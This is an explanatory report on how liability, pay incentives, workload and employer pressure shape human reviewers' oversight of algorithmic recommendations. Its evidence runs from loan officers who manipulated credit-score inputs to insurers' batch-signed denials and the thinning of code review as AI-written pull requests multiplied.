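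A jury may blame a doctor for giving unusual treatment as well as for ignoring the AI. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) separate these two reasons in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They repeated a US experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The dose was either standard or nonstandard, and the physician had chosen it either on the AI's recommendation or against it. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a reasonably careful physician could have made the same decision.

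| Dose the patient received | US adults | German adults |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI recommended | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI recommended | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 |

American participants rated the same dose about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Among German adults, the difference was significant only for the standard dose. The 248 German physicians in the study judged a nonstandard dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but its advice made no significant difference for a standard dose. Agreeing with AI seems to offer modest protection when either experts or laypeople judge the decision.

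These experiments measure what other people think of a reviewer, but reviewers may not anticipate those opinions or change their decisions because of them. In the survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 21 of 65 radiologists said they worried about legal vulnerability when overriding the AI. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation at Britain's National Health Service, radiologists were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with software that read chest X-rays, but soon became comfortable with it. They could see the patient's history and earlier images, which the software did not use.

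A loan officer usually answers to a manager or an auditor instead of a jury. Managers may know more than jurors about the system's errors, which should make them more forgiving, but they also decide whether the officer is promoted.

### Formal and real authority

Blame and paperwork affect what reviewers do with their doubts, but a reviewer must first know enough to have doubts. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one to a superior, who can always refuse. The superior also chooses how much effort to spend learning about the projects. A superior who knows them well picks the best one, but one who knows little does better to approve the recommendation, because choosing blindly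 could lead to a much worse project. In that case the subordinate has real authority, even though the superior keeps the formal right to decide.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, e is the probability that the subordinate knows the projects, and α is the average share of the superior's best possible result that the subordinate's favourite project delivers. An uninformed superior can expect αe of the best result, so knowing the projects adds the remaining 1 − αe. If αe is 0.98, it adds only 2%. Better recommendations therefore give the superior less reason to study the projects, and more control passes to whoever makes the recommendations.

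A credit committee that knows a borrower only from a memorandum drafted by software has the formal right to refuse the loan, but the tool and the people who configured it largely determine the outcome. Allegheny's call workers kept more real authority because they had their own sources of information. Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency as conditions that shift control to the subordinate, and a reviewer with a long queue of files faces both.

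In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who seldom interferes benefits because subordinates try harder to find good projects when they expect to get their way. The analogy with software does not extend to this benefit, because leaving software alone does not improve it. A bank whose reviewers lose real authority to software therefore gets no better recommendations in return.

### Blame without control

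A reviewer who has lost real authority may still take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for what the technology did, despite having had limited control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators wrongly concluded from their other readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but under conditions created by other people, including managers who had ignored earlier trouble with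 the filters where the accident began.

Elish's account of a fatal 2018 accident involving a self-driving Uber car is closer to a reviewer's situation, because the safety driver's job was to watch the system and intervene. The software failed to recognise a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

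Operators do not always take the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. Elish chose her cases to explain the concept, so they don't show how common it is. She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

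The Uber driver's experience seems to contradict the idea that following a system protects people. That protection may depend on whether someone else visibly backs the recommendation. A Kentucky judge could point to the legislature, but a loan officer whose signature turns a recommendation into a decision may have nobody to point to, especially if the bank tells customers and supervisors that a human makes every decision.

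Blame for missed errors increases B, but it makes reviewers more careful only if they have the means to find errors. Suppose the bank punishes missed errors so severely that B rises from 2 to 10, while the reviewer has so little information that reading a file reveals only 10% of errors instead of 80%. With k still at 1, reading is worth 0.02 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.018, or 65 seconds, hardly more than before. Refusing more loans is a safer way for the reviewer to avoid blame, since nobody can show that a refused applicant would have repaid.

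## What do pay and sales targets do to lending decisions?

Fear of blame can make a loan officer more likely to refuse a loan, while a bonus for new loans makes approval more likely. Researchers have better evidence on the effect of bonuses because they can compare decisions by similar officers under different pay schemes.

### One decision under three pay schemes

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, reports an experiment with 206 loan officers from Indian banks, half of whom had at least ten years' experience. A large lender supplied 676 old applications for unsecured small-business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. The officers saw what the lender had known at the time, but not how the loans had turned out. In each session, they reviewed six applications: four for loans that performed, one for a loan that defaulted and one that the lender had rejected. The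 researchers randomly assigned the pay scheme for each session.

| Pay in rupees | Baseline | Default penalty | Volume bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a loan that performs | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Approve a loan that defaults | 0 | −100 | 20 |
| Refuse a loan | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Session total for approving all six | 80 | 0 | 120 |
| Session total for approving only the four good loans | 100 | 200 | 80 |

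The session totals follow from the rates above them if the rejected application counts as a bad loan. Under the default penalty, an officer with perfect judgement earns 200 rupees more than one who approves everything. Under the baseline, the officer with perfect judgement earns 20 rupees more, and under the volume bonus, 40 rupees less.

The officers made more than 14,000 decisions. They approved 71% of applications under the baseline and about 8 percentage points more under the volume bonus, including many more of the loans that had defaulted. The volume bonus reduced the lender's profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan. Officers on the volume bonus still refused roughly a fifth of the files, giving up 20 rupees each time. Cole and colleagues think they did so out of concern for their reputation and careers.

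The default penalty made officers read more of each file. They became 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that had defaulted, but total approvals fell by less than 4 points. Profit per approved loan rose by about 3% of the median loan size.

Officers also rated each applicant's credit risk. The ratings did not affect their pay, and the researchers promised that nobody would check them. Yet officers on the volume bonus rated the same applicants as safer, by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the detailed results. The experiment cannot show whether they looked less hard for bad signs, wanted their ratings to justify their approvals, or convinced themselves that the loans were good. In the override threshold model, pay changes how sure a reviewer must be before acting, but these ratings suggest that it can also change how sure the reviewer is. A bank that monitors its loans through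 its officers' own ratings could therefore record a fall in risk when risk has actually risen.

The officers saw no automated recommendations, met no customers and did not have to find new business. The experiment isolates how pay affects the way officers read a file, but it leaves out much of their job.

### A US bank that started paying for volume

A pilot at one of the largest US banks put officers under similar pressure for a year of real lending. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) analysed more than 30,000 applications to the bank's small-business unit in New England. In 2004 all of the unit's loan officers, more than 130 people, earned a fixed salary. In January 2005 the bank cut the salaries of about half of them by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter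 on the speed of decisions. Officers qualified for the bonus only if a later review found no more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory.

A merger had left the bank with two personnel computer systems, and the bank chose which officers to move according to which system they were in. The choice was not random, but the two groups' applications and loans had not differed significantly in 2004, so Agarwal and Ben-David could compare how each group changed.

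Management wanted the officers to bring in new customers, but applications did not noticeably increase or improve in quality. The officers made about 31% more loans to the same kind of applicants, and the average loan grew by about 15%. They lent more than the customer had asked for in 17% of cases, compared with about 3.5% among officers on salary. The share of loans that defaulted within a year rose by between 24% and 28%, depending on the estimate, from a base of about 4%.

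The approved loans looked no riskier on paper than before. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that officers had stopped acting on unfavourable soft information, such as doubts raised by an interview with the owner. They could not observe such doubts directly, but the pattern of approvals fits this inference. In the bonus group's decisions, external credit scores counted for almost twice as much as in the salaried group's, and the officers' own risk ratings no longer had a statistically detectable influence.

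An officer who wants to lend more can therefore approve applicants with good scores and keep quiet about reasons for doubt, without ever contradicting the score. The officers in the pilot moved closer to the external scores as their loans got worse, which would have reassured a bank that treats agreement with its scores as a sign of sound lending. This bank's risk managers monitored overrides closely, but the default rate led them to recommend ending the pilot in early 2006. An earlier analysis by Agarwal and Wang (2009), apparently of the same pilot, concluded that the bank had lost money by switching to incentive pay.

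### How staff defeat a check they cannot override

A bank could respond by leaving the decision to software. The economist Roman Inderst concluded from a theoretical model that credit scoring lets banks give loan officers strong sales incentives without compromising the approval process, but evidence from a major European bank contradicts this.

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examined 242,011 consumer loan applications at that bank from May 2008 to June 2010. Software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24, using data such as age, income, debts and account history. It automatically rejected anyone rated worse than a cut-off, and the loan officer could not override the rejection. But the loan officer typed in the applicant's details. Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on the loans they made and not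 on whether customers repaid. The bank ranked officers against each other at least once a week.

After a rejection, an officer could change an entry and request a new rating. Berg and colleagues describe an application for €4,000 in May 2009, when an applicant needed a rating of 11 or better.

| Attempt | Debts entered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €23,000 | Rating of 12, so the system rejected the application |
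| 2 | €10,000 | Rating of 11, but the officer rejected the application by hand |
| 3 | €19,000 | Rating worse than 11 again |
| 4 | €10,000 | The application passed and the officer booked the loan |

On the second attempt, the officer also raised the customer's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950. A correction from €23,000 to €19,000 might have been honest, but the return to €10,000 is very hard to explain as an honest correction because the officer had just replaced that figure.

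The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. An auditor who opened the file would see a customer with €10,000 of debt, a passing rating and an officer who had followed it. The officer had in effect reversed a refusal by changing the data until the system gave a passing rating, so the file contains no override.

Berg and colleagues could see the earlier attempts only because a separate risk-management system had stored them. Most officers did not know that it did so. Of all 442,255 attempts, 20% failed to reach the cut-off, compared with only 13% of the final attempts, the ones in the official record.

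In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the sales targets unchanged, and the extra attempts moved to the new boundary. Officers made on average 0.83 more attempts on each application with a first rating of 12, which would have passed before the change but now failed. Some officers who tried again were surely correcting typing errors, but there is no reason why such errors should have become more common for exactly these customers.

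Default rates also suggest manipulation. Among loans that ended up exactly at the new cut-off, 10.1% defaulted within a year if the officer had made more than two attempts, compared with 7.8% of the others. Two rating classes further from the cut-off, the number of attempts made no such difference. If officers had been making the data more accurate, the change in the rating should have helped to predict repayment, but only the original rating did.

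The bank checked documents for a random sample of loans. An officer who invents income may be asked for a payslip, but leaving out a debt requires no document. The changes associated with higher default rates were reductions in debts and costs.

About nine in ten of the borrowers at the cut-off with more than two attempts had not defaulted after a year, so many officers may have believed that the customer would pay. But the bank had set its interest rates for safer customers. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate in the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year.

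### Countrywide's "Hustle"

Managers at the US mortgage lender Countrywide removed checks on its loans. After the market for subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) collapsed in 2007, Countrywide converted its subprime division to making prime loans. It sold these to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The division called its new process the High Speed Swim Lane, or HSSL, which became known as the "Hustle". Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not examine every loan, so they relied on Countrywide's assurance that the loans were of investment quality.

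The trial judge, Jed Rakoff, summarised the evidence in his *Memorandum Order* (2015). The division replaced trained underwriters with entry-level "loan specialists" and removed quality checkpoints. It suspended the pay penalty for poor-quality work, made pay depend more on volume, raised its lending targets and ran contests for staff. Internal reviewers rated 41% of the loans in a trial run as high risk. After the full launch the figure exceeded 80%, and staff corrected only 5% of the errors that led to these ratings before paying out the loans.

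The reviewers were still finding problems, but very little changed as a result. Rebecca Mairone, who headed the division, restricted who received their reports. Another executive pressed a colleague to put more resources into overturning the most serious findings of a separate audit department.

Countrywide's audit department, which examined loans after they were paid out, found about 30% of the division's loans ineligible for sale in early 2008. Countrywide argued that these internal reviews measured procedural slips rather than bad loans. The government's experts put the share of seriously defective Hustle loans at 42.8%.

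Rakoff wrote this summary when he refused to set aside the verdict, and a judge making that decision must read the evidence in the verdict's favour. It is also impossible to tell how much of the damage came from pay, because the division changed its staff, checks and targets at about the same time.

In October 2013 a jury found Mairone, Countrywide and its new owner, Bank of America, liable for fraud in a civil case. Rakoff imposed penalties of $1.27 billion on the companies and $1 million on Mairone. An appeals court reversed the judgment in May 2016. *Second Circuit Reverses $1.3 Billion Penalty* (2016), a memo by the law firm Davis Polk, explains that breaking a contract on purpose is not in itself fraud. The government had to prove that Countrywide already intended to break its promises when it signed the contracts, or that it made further false statements outside them, and it had tried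 to prove neither. The court did not hold that the loans were sound or that the missing checks were harmless.

### Pay as a remedy

The default penalty had the best results of the pay schemes in these studies, but no bank could copy it exactly. Cole and colleagues could pay officers at the end of the session because they already knew which loans had defaulted. A bank has to wait for that information, and the delay weakens the incentive.

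The researchers tested this by delaying some payments for three months. In these comparisons, officers had to spend 3 rupees to see each additional section of a file. The default penalty led them to buy 1.2 more sections per application than under the baseline when payment was immediate, but about 0.5 fewer than under that same immediate baseline when payment came three months later. Three months is short compared with the loans' median term of three years, although most defaults at this lender came within five months.

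When the volume bonus was delayed, officers still approved many loans, but those loans were more profitable than under an immediate bonus. Deferring pay thus seems to weaken whatever incentive the bonus creates. It can limit the harm from a volume bonus, but it also takes away much of the extra effort that a default penalty produces.

Cole and colleagues also gave some officers 200 rupees at the start, which they could lose by approving bad loans. This resembles a clawback of past bonuses. These officers put in slightly more effort and lent a little more cautiously, but neither difference was statistically significant in the detailed results.

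A penalty can also make officers refuse too much. If q is the probability of default, approving a loan under the default penalty pays an officer when

50(1 − q) − 100q > 0,

or when q is below one third. Suppose a bank raised the penalty to 950 rupees. The limit would fall to 50/(50 + 950), or 5%. If the bank makes money on applicants with a risk of up to 15%, its officers would now turn away everyone between 5% and 15%. Those customers would lose their loans, and the bank would never see the mistake in its default figures.

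The penalty in the experiment caused no such collapse in lending, but it did make officers avoid applicants whose ratings from other officers varied widely. Some of these applicants were presumably good customers with unusual circumstances, for whom human review should be most useful. The gain to the lender was also less certain when Cole and colleagues counted every application instead of only the approved loans.

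Rewarding accuracy would avoid this bias if the bank could also recognise a correct refusal. None of the three schemes distinguished correct refusals from incorrect ones, and the baseline paid 10 rupees for any refusal. A bank could reward staff for their judgement of old files with known outcomes, as the experimenters did, but officers might then take more care with those files than with live ones.

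Attaching a quality condition to a volume bonus may not be enough to prevent bad loans. The US pilot's 5% limit on unsatisfactory approvals did not stop defaults from rising, probably because a reviewer who checks a file afterwards cannot see doubts the officer never wrote down. The bank eventually went back to fixed salaries, which removed the reward for making bad loans but did not reward officers for reading files carefully.

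Some officers read carefully anyway. In the Indian experiment, an officer at the 75th percentile for effort looked at about 45% more sections than one at the 25th. Moving officers from the baseline to the default penalty led them to look at 23% more sections. A bank may therefore gain as much from choosing conscientious reviewers as from adjusting their bonuses.

Where staff enter the data, Berg and colleagues conclude that banks must either correct the incentives or have reliable ways to detect false entries. Banks could start as the researchers did, by keeping a record of every attempt and examining the loans that passed only after several attempts. They could also give independent risk managers a say in the decision, though this would not change how anyone is paid.

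### From older lending systems to AI

These studies cover lending between 2004 and 2010, and none tested staff who review recommendations from a modern machine-learning or generative system. The effects may differ in size for such staff. The US pilot ran during a credit boom, and the Indian participants received small sums for an hour's work.

Staff can manipulate the inputs to any type of model if they control some of the data and can try again, and they have reason to if they gain from a particular answer. In the European bank, officers made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account records that the officers could not alter. For the same reason, an AI system that takes income and debts directly from bank accounts should be harder to manipulate than one that relies on documents or descriptions supplied by an officer. If an officer can have a credit memorandum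 redrafted until it reads well, and the bank keeps only the final draft, the credit committee cannot see what changed between drafts, just as the auditor who sees only the fourth attempt cannot see what changed between attempts.

A more complex model might make it harder for officers to guess which entry to change, but this protection could fade as they learn from the results of their attempts. At the European bank, loans defaulted at a higher rate when the officer had used the scoring system more often. Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that practice made officers better at manipulating the system.

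Changes in pay can also make a model less accurate. Agarwal and Ben-David built a default model from the US bank's 2004 lending. It predicted 2005 defaults on loans made by salaried officers, but not on loans made by officers on the bonus. It failed mainly for loans larger than the customer had requested or unusually large for that kind of borrower, because the 2004 data contained few like them. A machine-learning model trained on past loans has the same weakness, so a bank that introduces a sales bonus needs to test its model again even if the software hasn't changed.

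Manipulated records also cause a problem when a bank uses them to train its next model. If customers who really owe €20,000 appear in the data with debts of €10,000, their defaults will make a debt of €10,000 look riskier than it is. The new model will then give worse ratings to customers whose loan officers truthfully report debts of €10,000.

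## What happens when employers discourage disagreement or leave no time for it?

Reviewers also face pressures other than pay. Some employers have discouraged disagreement by measuring how closely staff keep to the software's estimate or how often they override it. Others have given reviewers more cases than they can examine. The best-known examples come from US health insurance. Much of the evidence there comes from press reports about internal documents, and the companies dispute the reports' conclusions.

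### naviHealth's length-of-stay targets

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020, manages care after hospital stays for several of these plans, including UnitedHealth's. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how long they will need rehabilitation in a nursing home and the date they can leave.

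UnitedHealth said in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients and may approve coverage but not deny it. Coordinators who cannot tell whether care is medically necessary refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. By this account, nobody loses coverage without a doctor's individual review.

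The reported targets applied to staff who work with patients before a doctor makes that decision. Ars Technica, citing an investigation by the health news site STAT, reports that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and narrowed the margin to 1% in 2023. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One, Lynch, told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

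For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, a margin of 1% is about four hours. The Online Journalism Awards entry for STAT's series *Denied by AI* calls the target "overall", which suggests that it applied to an average across patients. If so, its effect depends on how many patients the average covers.

Suppose that a case manager has 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, and that the predictions are right on average but individual stays vary with a standard deviation of 8 days. If every patient stays exactly as long as needed, the total will typically differ from the predicted 1,000 days by about 57 days (8 × √50). The case manager would land within 1% of the prediction only about 14% of the time, and within 3% about 40% of the time. Across 10,000 patients, the typical difference would shrink to 0.4% of the total, and the company could meet a 1% target without influencing anyone's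 stay. Staff who must meet that target on a small caseload usually have to influence how long patients stay, even when the tool is unbiased. If one patient needs two extra weeks, the case manager has to make up the days by shortening other patients' stays.

If naviHealth enforced the target on individual case managers, as STAT reported, the target would therefore have put them under strong pressure to agree. It made no allowance for differences in patients' health, according to *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024). When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Ross and Herman, who wrote the series, obtained records in which a medical director cited the estimate of 16.6 days two days before a patient named Walter lost her coverage. Her insurer was another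 naviHealth client, Security Health Plan. The records show that the estimate was part of the physician's reasoning, but not that the physician would have decided differently without it.

naviHealth denies that the tool decides anything. A spokesman told KFF Health News that the company does not use nH Predict for coverage decisions and that its predictions of length of stay "are estimates only". Even if a physician makes every denial, a target could still influence which cases coordinators send to the physician and when they send them.

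### The case against UnitedHealth

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from a lawsuit that families of patients filed against UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The families allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 denials would go unchallenged. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. With so few appeals, the company would also seldom learn of its mistakes this way.

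In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. The company's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so the case depends partly on whether the human review was genuine.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026), required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to supplant physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth had offered personnel documents only for medical directors, but the court also ordered it to produce documents on the coordinators' performance evaluations, pay and discipline, which could confirm or refute the reported targets. The court put off deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions until later in the case.

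The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth adopted nH Predict and naviHealth's management of care together, so the figure does not show how much of the increase was due to the software rather than the company's other practices.

By autumn 2026 the case was moving towards class certification, the decision on whether the families can sue on behalf of all affected members. The court had changed the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on that question to 14 September. In August the two sides were still arguing over a defence UnitedHealth wanted to add. Humana, another naviHealth client, faces a similar suit.

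### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former staff, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed denials in batches. Cigna's PxDx system used a list of tests and procedures that the company accepted for particular diagnoses. When a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for denial and sent it to a medical director to sign. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

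The average of 1.2 seconds per claim is the total time divided by the number of claims, so it does not show that a doctor looked at each claim for that long. Doctors may have signed whole batches at once. One former Cigna doctor said of the process, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which at 1.2 seconds each is about 40 hours of work.

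Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PxDx to speed up payment of claims for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. When the reporters asked whether the process let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect" but declined to explain further or answer detailed questions about the numbers. According to The Hospitalist, patients in California sued over the system, alleging that Cigna had failed to review their claims fairly, and the suit was still ongoing in 2026.

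If the former employees are right, this was rubber-stamping. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. If no one examined a claim, no one could have found a reason to override the recommendation, regardless of exactly how many seconds the approval took.

The rubber-stamped denials were not necessarily wrong, however. A simple rule can be right most of the time, and Muney said the system only identified claims Cigna was entitled to refuse. But such a rule can fail, as when Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer later found the test medically necessary. Van Terheyden is a physician, and Cigna expected only 5% of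 patients to appeal.

Much of the appeal of batch signing is that it costs less than a real review. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. At a few hundred dollars each, the usual reviews would have cost more than the denials saved.

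Spending five minutes on each of 300,000 claims would also have taken 25,000 hours of doctors' time. If a full-time doctor works about 320 hours in two months, Cigna would have needed about 78 doctors for these claims alone. Instead, it sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The reporting does not cover what happened to doctors with low numbers, so it is unclear how much pressure the scorecards created.

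### Counting overrides in Allegheny County

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. The county had then been using its risk score for about five years.

Staff described monthly meetings at which an analytics team discussed how often workers had overridden the "mandatory" label that the tool puts on the highest scores. Nobody knew of an official limit, but in some months workers felt they had crossed an unspoken one. Some screeners and supervisors said this sometimes led them to agree with the score against their own judgement. One supervisor said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

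The paperwork also discouraged disagreement. Staff had to write out their reasons when they overrode a mandatory label, but not when they followed it. The tool's designers intended this step to make people reflect, but staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Requiring reasons for agreement too would remove this imbalance, though it would also add work.

Some staff had also tried to report possible errors in the score, but they got replies explaining why the score was right, and several gave up. Workers told the researchers that they disagreed with the tool less often than before. In the override threshold model, the meetings and forms raise k, the burden of any override. The replies reduce B, because reporting an error no longer seems to achieve anything.

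Pressure to limit overrides can prevent good ones as well as bad ones. Suppose staff would override 35 of 100 mandatory labels but feel safe overriding only 25. They will probably give up the ten that are hardest to defend in writing. These may include overrides based on a screener's impression, such as a sense from a phone call that two parents in a custody dispute are reporting each other out of spite. Repeated reports raise the score, which staff considered one of the tool's main weaknesses.

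The county had a reason to pay attention to overrides. The tool predicts harm over two years, while screeners concentrated on whether a child was safe now, so from the county's point of view an override based only on immediate safety could be a mistake. Kawakami and colleagues did not check how the cases turned out, so they cannot say whether the staff who gave way were right to doubt the score.

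Some of the pressure favoured disagreeing with the tool. Caseworkers, who carry out the investigations, complained about being sent cases that supervisors had approved against their own judgement. One supervisor screened out a family with a middling score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers. A screener estimated that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff only followed the tool.

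These accounts come from 13 people in one office and show how pressure works, but not how often it changes a decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers overrode about a third of mandatory labels in the tool's early years, so workers were not simply approving every recommendation then. But those data predate the interviews and cannot show whether overrides later declined, as staff said they did.

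### When volume rises and staffing does not

A reviewer with too many cases may be under pressure to agree even if nobody objects to overrides, because accepting a recommendation takes one click, while overriding it takes time the reviewer needs for other cases.

A hypothetical bank has five credit reviewers who each spend six hours a day reviewing, for a total of 1,800 minutes. With 150 recommendations a day, they can spend 12 minutes on each. The bank then automates its application process and the volume doubles to 300, which leaves six minutes for each. In both periods, 2% of recommendations are wrong. Reviewers find 60% of the errors when they have 12 minutes, but only 20% when they have six, because they no longer have time to open the borrower's accounts.

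| | Wrong recommendations per day | Caught | Missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 files, all read carefully | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 300 files, all read hurriedly | 6 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 20% |
| 300 files, a random half read carefully | 6 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 30% |
| 300 files, the riskier half read carefully | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 40% |

If the riskier half of the files contains two thirds of the errors, as in the last row, the bank still misses three times as many errors as before. In this example, reading half the files properly is better than skimming all of them, but a team that must sign every file may not feel free to openly read only half.

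If reviewers hurry through every file and make no wrongful overrides, the override rate falls from 1.2% to 0.4%. A manager could mistake this for an improvement in the software, although the quality of its recommendations has not changed.

The example also leaves out the time an override takes. If documenting one and calling the customer takes 48 minutes, the reviewer could have handled four other files in that time at the old pace, or eight at the new one. Rising volume therefore increases k even when the forms stay the same.

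### A software company that doubled its output

Code review is a source of detailed data on what happens when automation produces more work than people can check. A developer submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before the company merges it into the product. When AI wrote the change, the colleague is reviewing an automated draft.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer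 had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in the number of pull requests gives a rough estimate of how the absolute numbers changed.

| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
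| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that reviewers commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Almost all the additional pull requests went through with either a human approval without comment or no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI grew from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically.

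A silent approval, like a low override rate, isn't proof of rubber-stamping, since AI-written code might have needed fewer comments. But among pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. They were also no less likely to get a human review. Review became thinner for all code, and reviewers do not seem to have singled out AI-written changes for easy approval.

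Two studies of open-source software, where anyone may contribute, give mixed evidence on how closely AI-assisted code is reviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations that develop AI software. Pull requests showing signs of AI use typically had a review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than others, which stayed at about 80%. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors may account for it.

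### What flat error rates can hide

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality at the software company. They describe the merge rate, the share of pull requests accepted, as essentially flat, though it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

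The merge rate is a poor measure of code quality because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. If they become more lenient while the code gets worse, the merge rate can stay the same. He and colleagues make this point and put more weight on reverts, which happen after review.

To revert a change, someone has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. Defects that surface after a year, or that make the program harder to maintain, may never lead to a revert. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones from AI-written code.

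Even if the rate of harmful changes stays constant, a company that merges three times as many changes will merge three times as many harmful ones. The flat rates are evidence against the fear that thinner human review would quickly let through a lot of obviously broken code. They could reflect good AI-written code, automated reviewers catching what people used to catch, or errors that nobody has found yet. The study's data cannot show which of these explanations apply, and they come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

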